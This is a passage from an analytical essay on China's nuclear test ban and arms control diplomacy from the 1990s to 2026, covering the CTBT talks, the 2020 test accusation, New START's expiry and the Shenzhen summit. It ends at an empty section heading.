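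Russia, Britain and Pakistan also wanted a strict rule for the treaty's entry into force, and Johnson describes the British delegation as its most vocal supporter among the nuclear powers. Australia, Mexico, Japan and others warned that a single country could keep the treaty out of force for years. The United States suggested a conference that could waive the requirement, but paid little attention to the problem until late in the talks. India objected to any rule that pressed it to join, and demanded a timetable for nuclear disarmament.

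China won a rule that the treaty can take effect only after all 44 listed countries ratify it. The list includes India, Israel, Pakistan and China itself, so each of them has a veto. India refused to accept the text, and the Conference ended its talks in August 1996 without consensus. Supporters then took the unusual step of bringing the treaty to the UN General Assembly, as described in Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). The Assembly approved it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

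Zou and Johnson disagree about how much the entry-into-force rule mattered to Beijing. Zou says China held firm on two issues near the end, inspections and entry into force. Johnson reports that Sha considered it very important to bind the three countries, but used "make or break" language only about inspections and peaceful explosions. If Johnson is right, a more flexible rule might have brought the treaty into force without losing China.

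Zou's ranking is more convincing here. Ramaker's May draft already contained a strict rule, so Sha had no need to threaten anyone. Johnson's own Dutch sources also recalled that China and Russia had insisted they would not accept a chairman's draft without such a rule. China did give up peaceful explosions for very little in return, which suggests that they mattered less to Beijing than Sha's public statements implied.

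### Stalling and bargaining

The other nuclear powers also slowed the talks. France and Britain wanted an exemption for safety tests until April 1995, and France did not want to finish the talks before its presidential election that May. The United States wanted countries to be able to withdraw easily from the treaty after ten years, but dropped the idea in January 1995. That summer the Pentagon pushed to allow tests with yields of up to 500 tons, which stalled the negotiations until Clinton overruled it. Russia, angry that it had been left out of the decision to ban even the smallest explosions, did not formally accept that ban until May 1996, after China had.

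The Acronym Institute concludes that France and China both had domestic reasons to prevent an agreement before 1996, in China's case because it wanted to keep testing. Some negotiators suspected that China might hold up the talks until the American election of November 1996, hoping that a Republican president would reject the treaty and take the blame. China's concessions in the spring and summer of 1996 do not fit this theory.

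| Demand | Result | Tally |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful explosions | Banned, with a clause that lets members ask for a change | Traded |
| No first use and security assurances | Left out | Dropped |
| Ban on even the smallest explosions | Accepted, in Australian wording | Won |
| Satellites and pulse sensors | Left out | Dropped |
| No national intelligence | Allowed, with limits | Traded |
| Two-thirds vote for inspections | 30 of 51 votes | Traded |
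| Strict rule on entry into force | 44 named countries must ratify | Won |

China was both stalling and bargaining, and the balance changed over time. Until early 1996 it conceded little, and every month without a treaty gave its scientists more time. From March it gave up one position after another, and it held its last test on 29 July, the day the Conference began its final session. China's expensive satellite plan and its claim to peaceful explosions helped it delay, but it got little or nothing for them. It fought for the inspection vote until August, when further delay could have lost it the treaty, so that demand was almost certainly sincere.

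Zou stresses that China promised in October 1993 to help conclude a treaty by 1996 and kept that promise. Johnson believes that China entered the talks without having firmly decided to join. Both accounts can be true, because a 1996 deadline left China time to finish its tests and see what the others would offer. Zou had belonged to the delegation she was defending, and Johnson had campaigned for the treaty that China seemed to be delaying. But Johnson criticizes the British and American delegations at least as sharply, so her account of Chinese delay is harder to dismiss as bias.

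China did best when other nuclear powers wanted the same thing or could tolerate it. France and the United States chose a complete ban for their own reasons, Russia and Britain wanted the strict rule on entry into force, and three nuclear powers were ready to accept a larger majority for approving inspections. No other nuclear power firmly supported China on no first use, satellites or peaceful explosions. China could have blocked the treaty over any of these, but it would have been blamed for the treaty's failure.

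## The last Chinese tests, the 1996 signature and the record since

China kept testing throughout the Geneva talks. According to the Wisconsin Project's *China Nuclear Milestones*, China refused in 1992 to join a moratorium with the United States, Russia, Britain and France. In 1995 it said it would stop only when a comprehensive ban took effect.

The table lists China's tests from 1990 onward alongside the diplomacy of the time. The yields from 1992 onward are estimates published by the Wisconsin Project. The 1990 yield is the range that Atomic Archive's *China's Nuclear Tests* gives for all Chinese tests between 1986 and 1990.

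| Date | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Diplomacy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 1990 | 3–250 | No test ban talks under way |
| 16 August 1990 | 3–250 | Two months before the last Soviet test |
| 21 May 1992 | 660–1,000 | Two months after China joined the NPT |
| 25 September 1992 | 1–20 | Two days after the last American test |
| 5 October 1993 | 40–80 | On the same day, China promised to help conclude a treaty by 1996 |
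| 10 June 1994 | 10–100 | Geneva talks under way since January |
| 7 October 1994 | 40–150 | Over a thousand disputed passages in the draft |
| 15 May 1995 | 40–150 | Four days after NPT members made that treaty permanent |
| 17 August 1995 | 20–80 | France and the United States had just accepted a ban on explosions of any size |
| 8 June 1996 | 20–80 | Two days after China gave up its demand for peaceful explosions |
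| 29 July 1996 | 1–5 | First day of the Conference's final session |

The estimates are wide because outsiders calculated them from seismic waves, and the same explosion shakes hard rock more than soft ground. The number of tests is also slightly uncertain. Most sources count 45, Atomic Archive counts 47, and seismologists at IRIS called the last one "at least the 44th".

China tested more often in the 1990s than in the decade before. Atomic Archive counts nine tests from 1981 to 1990 and eleven in the following six years. The table has only nine for those six years, which is still a faster rate. In 1986 two of China's most senior bomb designers, Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, had urged the leadership to speed up testing. They expected the leading powers to agree on a ban once those powers had little left to learn, which is the freeze effect, and they wanted China to finish the necessary tests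 before a ban.

The testing program probably set the timetable for China's diplomacy. Four months after its weapons scientists named September 1996 as a possible end date for testing, China promised a treaty by 1996. After the test of 8 June 1996, China said it would carry out one more and then stop, and it did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The schedule hurt China diplomatically, because every test after 1993 took place while the other powers were negotiating a ban or, except for France in 1995 and 1996, had stopped testing. Japan suspended most of its grant aid to China in August 1995 in protest.

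### What the last tests achieved

Foreign analysts believe that China used the series mainly to develop smaller and safer warheads for mobile missiles. China's older long-range missiles burned liquid fuel and stood at fixed sites, where an enemy could find them. A missile on a truck can be hidden, but it has to be smaller, so it needs a lighter warhead. Kristensen and colleagues link the 1990s tests to the warhead now on the mobile DF-31.

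Safety also matters more for a warhead that travels by road. Designers want it to be "one-point safe", which means that there will be no nuclear explosion if an accident sets off the explosive around the core at a single point. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe several series of small American tests for this purpose. China has not published the aims of its own tests, so the claim that it improved safety is less certain than the link to the DF-31.

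The yields alone are weak evidence of what the tests were for. Apart from a very large test in May 1992, every test after 1990 was at or below 150 kilotons, which could mean that China was testing smaller warheads or testing bigger ones at reduced power.

By the end of the series, China could enlarge its arsenal with technology it already had, so the test ban would not have prevented an expansion. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, writing as the talks ended, judged in *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (1996) that China had the technical capacity to double or triple its nuclear force. He started from a rough estimate of 300 strategic warheads, so the larger force would have had 600 to 900.

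### The decision to sign

The Chinese government announced its moratorium on the evening of the last test, 29 July 1996. This was a larger concession than China had offered in 1995, when it said it would stop testing only when a treaty entered into force. The 1996 treaty never has, so under the earlier position China could have gone on testing for the next thirty years without breaking its word.

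China signed the treaty on 24 September, the second country to do so after the United States. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, by the delegation member Zou Yunhua, attributes the decision to China's wish to move with an international trend toward cooperation and its need for a peaceful environment in which to develop its economy. Zou also says that China had already established an effective nuclear force for self-defense. The other reasons would probably not have been enough without that force, because the same wish for good relations had not persuaded China to stop testing in 1992.

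China has published no record of the internal debate, so it is easier to identify the institutions that opposed the ban than the individuals. The weapons scientists had already described their objections to American visitors in 1993. Many military strategists also had reason to dislike a ban. Johnston found that Chinese writers in restricted military publications favored "limited deterrence", which meant having enough kinds of nuclear weapon, including short-range and battlefield weapons, to control a war as it escalated. He found none who explicitly rejected the idea. Not all of these officers were writing about the treaty, but it would make the weapons they wanted harder to develop.

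The weapons institutes got time to finish the test series and an assurance that their work would continue. Zou wrote in 1998 that China would keep its weapons safe and reliable without nuclear testing, which requires laboratories, computers and people who understand warheads. It is unclear whether the leaders offered this continued work as part of an explicit bargain or whether it followed from keeping the arsenal.

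China had run far fewer tests than the United States when it stopped, and it gave up more future knowledge by stopping. Rodgers and Bermudez warn Washington against resuming full-scale tests because the United States has the best data and computer models, so its adversaries would learn more from a new round of testing. If they are right, those adversaries also lose more when every country stops. The Pentagon said in 2025 that China was probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, which a country with a long record of small tests could develop with more confidence.

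The signature is therefore the strongest example in China's record of a latecomer accepting a freeze that hurt it. But China signed only after completing the tests it considered most urgent. In 1963, fourteen months before its first explosion, it had refused a much weaker ban.

### Why neither China nor the United States has ratified

A treaty normally doesn't bind a country fully until its government has ratified it as well as signed it. President Clinton signed for the United States, but ratification needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests and feared that American warheads would become unreliable without testing. The Chinese government had sent the treaty to its legislature by 2000, but the legislature has never voted on it.

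Most other countries have ratified the treaty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still publishes an undated account written when 155 countries had signed and 52 had ratified. By February 2026, 187 had signed and 178 had ratified, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organization in Vienna that runs the treaty's monitoring network. To take effect, the treaty needs ratification by all 44 countries on its list, and nine of those ratifications are missing: China, the United States, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt and North Korea. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States.

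American supporters of the treaty argue that China is waiting for the United States and would ratify the treaty if the Senate approved it. Chinese officials say that they support the treaty and that ratification is a matter for their legislature. Skeptics in Washington doubt that China would ratify, and point out that even if it did, the treaty would remain out of force because of countries such as North Korea.

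Nobody can check these claims until the United States ratifies. But China has little reason to ratify first. Its ratification alone would not bring the treaty into force, and it loses almost nothing by waiting while the other large powers refrain from testing. The strict rule on entry into force that China wanted in Geneva also lets it benefit from the ban without facing inspections. The United States benefits in the same way, so the delay is not evidence of Chinese bad faith in particular.

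### The ban on bomb material, and weapons in space

The next treaty on the agenda was a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium needed for nuclear bombs. The Conference on Disarmament agreed in March 1995 to negotiate one but has held only a few weeks of talks, in 1998.

Such a ban would have a strong freeze effect if it left existing stocks alone. The United States and the Soviet Union had each produced enough material for tens of thousands of warheads, and could reuse it. China had built only about 600 warheads in its history. The ban would cap China's arsenal while leaving the United States and Russia with more material than they could use.

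From 1999 China insisted that the Conference also negotiate a treaty against weapons in space. The United States refused, and because the Conference works by consensus, the fissile material talks could not start either.

China made this connection because of American missile defense. Suppose China has 20 missiles that can reach the United States, and an American first strike destroys 16. The remaining four might deter an attack if nothing can stop them, but even a modest defense might shoot down all four. China could restore the threat by building more warheads, which would take more fissile material. It did not want to give up production before it knew how large a defense it would face. American planners also expected missile defense to rely on sensors in space, and perhaps one day on weapons there, so a space treaty offered China a way to limit the defense itself.

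These worries grew in 2002, when the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty that had banned nationwide missile defenses. Saalman (2012), in *China's Evolution on Ballistic Missile Defense*, reviewed more than 2,000 Chinese journal articles on the subject. Many of the writers saw Russia as the only country able to balance American nuclear power, and concluded that if Moscow could not prevent the withdrawal, nobody could. President Obama later assured Russia that it had enough missiles to overwhelm American defenses, but this did not reassure China, which had far fewer.

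Chinese research also changed. Saalman found that until about 2002, most technical articles dealt with ways to get past a missile defense, such as decoys and jamming. After that, more of them studied how to build interceptors. China could not ban missile defenses, so it learned to build them. It destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in 2007 and used related technology to intercept a missile in 2010.

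In August 2003, China stopped insisting that the Conference on Disarmament negotiate a treaty on space alongside a ban on producing fissile material, and agreed that it could negotiate the ban while only discussing space. Linking the two had not stopped American missile defense, and it had let other governments blame China for the deadlock. China lost nothing by the concession, because after the Conference adopted a similar work program in 2009, Pakistan blocked its implementation. A ban would have left Pakistan with less fissile material than India.

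China's original objection was reasonable for a country with a small arsenal, but it also left China free to produce more material. China has never declared a moratorium on production, although the other four recognized nuclear powers have. In April 2026 France said it would urge all five to discuss one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The dispute over space also continues. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports that China worries about Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, and that Washington worries China may put weapons in orbit.

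### The accusation of secret tests

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, the United States accused China of breaking its promise to stop testing. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly carried out nuclear explosions and had prepared for tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tons. He dated one test to 22 June 2020. Liang (2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the 1996 treaty, in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China had probably carried out weapon-related "tests or experiments" in 2018.

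Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, presented some evidence on 17 February. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometers from the Lop Nur test site, recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Yeaw said it was very unlikely to be anything but a single explosion. According to the Star Tribune, he based this on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said the signal did not look like mining. He also complained that China had refused to allow monitoring stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows to its own test site in Nevada.

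The event was tiny by the standards of nuclear testing. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for ten Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996. Each whole-number increase in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so even the weakest of those tests shook the ground more than a hundred times as strongly as this event did.

China denied the charge. Its ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China was keeping its commitment to suspend testing (Isachenkov and Keaten (2026), *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*). A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the charge a pretext for American tests. Lin's suspicion had some basis, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before he accused China. But a motive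 for the accusation is not evidence about what happened in 2020.

### What the seismologists found

The CTBTO at first said that its network had detected nothing on that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 GMT on the day in question. They were far below the roughly 500 tons at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, so the organization could not determine their cause. The published coordinates are about 60 kilometers apart. That seems to conflict with Yeaw's account of a single explosion, although locations for such weak signals can be badly wrong.

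NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found a small signal from the same region at the same time. Its compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their path, were strong compared with its sideways shear waves. Explosions tend to produce this pattern, but earthquakes can show it too, especially when most of the evidence comes from one good station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

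Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of one group of test tunnels taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020, and saw no significant change. This is weak evidence of innocence, because Lop Nur is very large and work inside a tunnel may leave no trace above ground. The two analysts also note that American intelligence agencies have sources the public lacks.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) is the most detailed search of the seismic data. Standard processing looks for a sudden rise in energy above the background noise. Kitov instead compared the records with the wave patterns of 76 known events in the region, a method that can find signals about ten times weaker. It found 30 events from 21 to 23 June, 12 of them on 22 June, and the regular bulletin had listed only one of the 30. Most were in places with earlier earthquakes or industrial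 activity, and their timing suggested mining. Kitov did not identify any of them as a nuclear test. But a computer produced the list and no analyst has reviewed each event, so it mainly shows how many small tremors an investigator would have to rule out.

### Could China have hidden a larger explosion?

DiNanno said that China had muffled its tests by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity. The air in the cavity absorbs much of the shock, so the surrounding rock moves less. American officials later put the 2020 explosion at 10 tons. The table shows how large the explosion could have been if 10 tons was only its apparent size. The factors for rock and salt come from a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that Liang summarizes, and the factor for tunnels comes from Kitov.

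| Where the device explodes | Reduction in apparent yield | Real yield behind a 10-ton signal |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | Up to 70 times | Up to 700 tons |

A muffled explosion in rock would fit the American claim about planned yields in the hundreds of tons. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China carried out its earlier tests there in granite and other rock. Hiding a test in hard rock is also riskier. Kitov points out that radioactive material can seep through cracks to the surface, and according to the 2012 report, a tester could not be sure in advance how well the muffling would work.

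China could have learned something useful from such a test. According to the 2012 report, explosions below 100 tons can help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 and 1,000 tons can help designers improve or check compact warheads. Rodgers and Bermudez add that China may have wanted to learn how to detect other countries' hidden tests, or that a safety experiment may have accidentally produced a nuclear yield. This happened in American experiments, including a 1957 safety test that unexpectedly released 500 tons.

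Experts also disagree about how clearly the treaty defines a forbidden explosion. Rodgers and Bermudez say it contains no agreed definition, which is true of the text. Liang says, in effect, that all the negotiators understood it to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and even Yeaw acknowledges that the five nuclear powers agreed on this. If China caused a 10-ton nuclear explosion, it violated the ban as they understood it.

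Instruments recorded at least one very small event in the Lop Nur region at the time the United States gave, and the waves at the best station resembled those of an explosion. Public evidence does not establish that the event was an explosion, that it was nuclear, or that China muffled it, but it does not clear China either. The treaty allows inspections in such cases only after it enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has helped bring that about.

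### Quiet talks and possible visits

The two governments have discussed the accusation in private. Williams's *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that they talked on the margins of multilateral meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also reports similar quiet meetings during the year. Neither government has announced a result.

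In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France proposed that the five recognized nuclear powers discuss ways to build confidence about testing, including better detection of very small explosions. On 30 September the United States, acting on its own, set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to recognize low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

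The most concrete idea is for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported on 6 October that the Trump administration was pressing for this. CNN added that China had suggested visits to weapons laboratories instead. Three days later, however, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not proposed any reciprocal visits. On 8 October Yeaw told a meeting at the United Nations that the treaty was unverifiable, in a presentation that diplomats described as confrontational.

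The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes how American weapons scientists and intelligence staff once toured nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including Lop Nur, and collected information on the geology and depth of the test tunnels. A visit today could still be useful, because an underground nuclear explosion leaves radioactive debris that lasts for decades. But the visitors would have to know which tunnel to examine, and China would have to let them drill.

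## The proposal for three-way limits and China's answers, 2019 to 2026

The 1996 test ban restricts what China can learn about nuclear weapons, but not how many it can own. In April 2019 President Trump told his officials to prepare for an agreement with Russia and China that would cover all their nuclear weapons. The Chinese Foreign Ministry answered in May that China would not take part in any three-way negotiation on nuclear disarmament.

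New START was then due to expire in February 2021, though Washington and Moscow could extend it for up to five years. Trump's officials disliked the treaty because it left out Russia's short-range weapons and all of China's, so they delayed the extension while trying to bring China in. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, describes this as a failed gambit that made progress with Russia depend on a three-way deal. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for such treaties.

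### Empty chairs in Vienna

Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, met the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, in Vienna on 22 June 2020. The United States had also invited China, which had declined. The Americans put small Chinese flags in front of empty chairs, and Billingslea posted a photograph of them online, complaining that China had not shown up.

Fu Cong, head of the arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry, called it an odd scene. On 8 July he told reporters in Beijing that China would be happy to join the talks the next day if the United States was ready to cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level, but that he knew the United States would not do this.

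Billingslea wanted an agreement with strong verification that covered every warhead, but Washington never published a ceiling for China or said whether all three countries would have the same one. The table applies the main possibilities to 2020 stockpiles, using the official American figure and the Atomic Archive's estimates for Russia and China.

| Version | United States (3,750) | Russia (4,310) | China (350) |
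|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at existing levels | No change | No change | No growth |
| Everyone cuts by half | Loses 1,875 | Loses 2,155 | Loses 175 |
| Common ceiling at the American level | No change | Loses 560 | May add 3,400 |
| Common ceiling of 1,000 | Loses 2,750 | Loses 3,310 | May add 650 |
| Common ceiling at China's level | Loses 3,400 | Loses 3,960 | No growth |
| Declarations and inspections only | Little new, since it already exchanged data with Russia | Little new, for the same reason | Reveals the size of its force, and perhaps where it is |

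Washington can't have wanted a common ceiling at its own level, because that would have let China expand its arsenal more than tenfold. Fu's version would have required the United States to give up 91 percent of its warheads. A freeze was the easiest option for Washington to accept. It would have kept the American advantage at almost eleven to one and blocked the 270 or so warheads China has added since, which are more than two-fifths of its present arsenal.

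A freeze would have required China to be open about its arsenal, though openness may look like a milder demand than a limit. Outside estimates of China's stockpile differed by more than 100 warheads, and negotiators could not have frozen a number that only China knew. China would have had to declare its arsenal first and then let others check the declaration.

Washington soon relaxed its demand. In August Billingslea said that the United States would first seek a framework with Russia, which China would join later. By October the Americans and Russians were discussing a one-year freeze on all their warheads without China. They could not agree on how to verify it, and early in 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin extended New START for five years.

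Fu's reply was a debating point, but it shows how much China's terms had changed. China had asked for cuts by half in 1982 and later for "drastic" cuts, and it was now asking for equality.

### One meeting, and a treaty China preferred

The Biden administration made a smaller request. On 6 November 2023, Mallory Stewart of the State Department met Sun Xiaobo, Fu's successor, in Washington. The Americans asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical steps to reduce nuclear and space risks. Their public account of the meeting did not mention limits on numbers.

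In July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry announced that it had suspended the talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. As of December 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the two countries had not held another meeting on nuclear arms control, apart from quiet contacts in 2026 about alleged nuclear tests.

The freeze effect cannot explain this decision, because talks about hotlines or launch warnings would not have fixed China's arsenal at any level. China seems to have treated the talks as something the United States wanted and could have only if it gave way on Taiwan. China had taken a similar position in 1965, when it told American officials that Taiwan must come before disarmament. It may also have disliked the American emphasis on openness, which a country with a small arsenal has reason to resist, but it did not give that as its reason.

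China meanwhile proposed its own agreement in 2024, in which the five recognized nuclear powers would promise, by treaty or at least in a joint statement, not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. China had already made a no-first-use promise in 1964, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France all keep the option of first use and would have had to change their policies.

Still, the proposal had substance. It would have met China's oldest request, and American agreement would have tested whether China was willing to give anything in return. China could have made the proposal more attractive by offering some information about its forces, which would have made the promise easier to believe. Instead, it broke off the only talks where the two countries could have discussed such an exchange.

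### The white paper of November 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and again called for nuclear talks with Russia and China. CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Nuclear Arms Talk* (2025) records Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning's answer on 7 November. She said China's forces were not on the same level as those of the United States or Russia, and that asking China to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" was "unfair, unreasonable, and unfeasible".

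Three weeks later China published a white paper on arms control, its first in twenty years. It says that the countries with the largest arsenals should make drastic and substantive cuts in a verifiable, irreversible and legally binding way, and that all the nuclear powers should join the process when conditions are ripe. It also says that China keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires.

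It does not specify how large the cuts should be, what would make conditions ripe, or how many warheads China has, so other governments cannot tell from it what would get China to join negotiations. China's demand that others cut verifiably is also awkward because China has never declared its own stockpile, though Beijing could reply that it accepts verification as part of a treaty and has not yet signed one that limits its warheads.

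### The end of New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after it expired, if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026.

China was never a party to New START but wanted it to survive. CGTN's *China calls on U.S., Russia to uphold nuclear disarmament responsibilities* (2025) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman urged both countries in September 2025 to resume implementing it. In February 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, asked the United States to respond positively to Putin's offer. China had an obvious interest in the treaty, which limited the two larger arsenals and required nothing of China.

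American officials, for their part, described what should replace the treaty in several different ways:

| Date in 2026 | Official | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | President Trump | China should take part, but he would make a deal with Russia alone |
| 4 February | Marco Rubio, secretary of state | True arms control is impossible without China |
| 6 February | Thomas DiNanno, State Department | A new agreement must cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growth |
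| 17 February | Christopher Yeaw, State Department | "Multilateral strategic stability talks" should come first |

The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) points out that DiNanno did not explain where such talks would take place or what each country would gain from them. He did say that the United States had warheads in reserve and could deploy more of them if the president ordered it. In its February proposal, the United States therefore demanded that China address its buildup and warned of an American expansion, but offered China no concession.

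Shen replied to DiNanno the same day, saying that China "will not take part in nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage". On 27 February Mao Ning said that it was "neither fair, reasonable, nor realistic" to ask China to join them. Yeni Şafak's *China rejects US demand to join trilateral nuclear disarmament talks* (2026) shortened this to "unfair and unrealistic", which summarizes China's position well but is not her exact wording.

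Nearly all these refusals include the words "at this stage". China can therefore say that it has not rejected disarmament talks for good, and it can still decide when the next stage begins.

China repeated its refusal in October, after Trump said he was talking to Russia and China about getting rid of nuclear weapons (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump says US is holding denuclearization talks with Russia, China*). When a German reporter asked Mao Ning about this on 16 October, she answered that taking part in "so-called" disarmament negotiations at this stage was not fair, reasonable or possible (Meng, 2026, *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*).

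On the same day Li Chijiang, now China's disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations committee that "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" should make drastic and substantive reductions. According to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026), he went on to quote an American slogan about having the world's most robust deterrent, which shows that he meant the United States. But Russia has the larger stockpile. China had demanded the same of both superpowers in 1982, and as recently as February Shen had said that both should cut first. Singling out Washington fit China's friendship with Moscow better than the principle that the biggest arsenals should shrink first.

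### What the three leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. It was the first time the three countries' leaders had met as a group. The Americans wanted to discuss disarmament, and a month earlier the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had said that China was not ready for this, according to *Песков* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT.

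After an 80-minute meeting, the leaders issued the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), which has four numbered points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The fourth has two sentences on nuclear weapons, in which the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

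The three countries have therefore committed to talk about reducing risk, which need not change any of their arsenals, and about preventing proliferation, which concerns other countries' weapons. The declaration contains no limit, freeze or cut, and no exchange of data or inspections. It gives no date or list of attendees for the first meeting. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the document set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, promised only that officials would keep in touch at working level.

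It is also weaker than the statement the same three countries issued with Britain and France in January 2022. That statement contained the same sentence about nuclear war, but added that the countries wanted progress toward disarmament, with a world free of nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. Kimball makes this comparison in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026), and adds that the five countries have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without concrete results on arms control. They held its latest session in New York in October, six weeks before Shenzhen.

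Even so, in Shenzhen China accepted a three-way format with the United States and Russia on nuclear matters, which it had refused for seven years because the format suggests that the three arsenals are comparable. It accepted only once the subject was no longer disarmament. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) quotes Xi calling for mechanisms for crisis communication, so China may want part of this dialogue for its own sake.

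Russia was less encouraging. Ryabkov, who had faced Billingslea in Vienna, said the day after the summit that there were no grounds to talk about starting a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or among all three countries. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) adds that he thought the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer. His remark does not strictly contradict the declaration, since risk reduction is not arms control, but he gave no sign that Russia was in a hurry to begin either.

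By the time the Arms Control Association published its December issue, none of the governments had begun negotiations on limits in any format.

### What Xi left out

In his published remarks, Xi said that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time". China has said much the same since 1963. But the Arms Control Association noticed that he did not repeat the condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts.

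Xi's omission of the demand for American cuts could signal a softer position. His words on nuclear policy carry more weight than a spokeswoman's, and his officials would have prepared them carefully. The simpler explanation is that he was hosting both men and did not want to lecture them in front of the cameras. His ambassador had restated the demand only five weeks earlier, and Beijing has not withdrawn it. If Chinese officials also leave it out of their statements at the next United Nations or NPT meeting, a softer position will look much more likely.

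### Two thousand warheads

Trump gave the most specific number in the dispute when he described China's position to Fox News before the summit. He said he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that China had answered that it would, but had asked whether the United States would reduce its own arsenal by 2,000 weapons. He called that "a hard thing" for him to do.

The offer Trump described, if it was real, would have the United States cut 2,000 of its 3,700 warheads, or 54 percent, which is close to the half that China asked for in 1982. The United States would keep 1,700 and China about 620, so the ratio would fall from six to one to less than three to one. China would also have set a condition that another government could meet, which it had not done since it dropped the 50 percent figure in 1988.

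No Chinese official has confirmed the offer, and Trump was speaking loosely. The editors of *Arms Control Today* inserted the word "stop" in the published quotation. Trump may have been repeating a remark by Xi, describing a paper from a diplomat or giving his own idea of what China would say. He was also vague about the arsenals themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Deal limiting nuclear weapons with Xi, Vladimir Putin will be hard* reports that he put Russia's arsenal at 3,800 weapons and China's at 400 to 500, both below the usual estimates.

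The exchange would raise problems even if China meant it. Other countries could not rely on a promise to stop building unless they could count China's weapons, though Trump said that inspections of all three countries would be "fine". Russia would also have to cut, because otherwise it would have 4,400 warheads to America's 1,700. And Trump did not say whether China would stop building when the Americans agreed to cut or only after they had finished. At the rate America and Russia dismantle warheads, waiting for the cuts to finish could give China many more years to build.

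After the summit, Trump told Reuters that Xi agreed with him on the concept of limiting nuclear weapons. But he added that it was very hard for a country with 4,000 weapons, meaning the United States, to say it would give up half. This was a rare case of an American president publicly considering the kind of cut that China says it is waiting for, though he doubted he could make it.

### The case for including China

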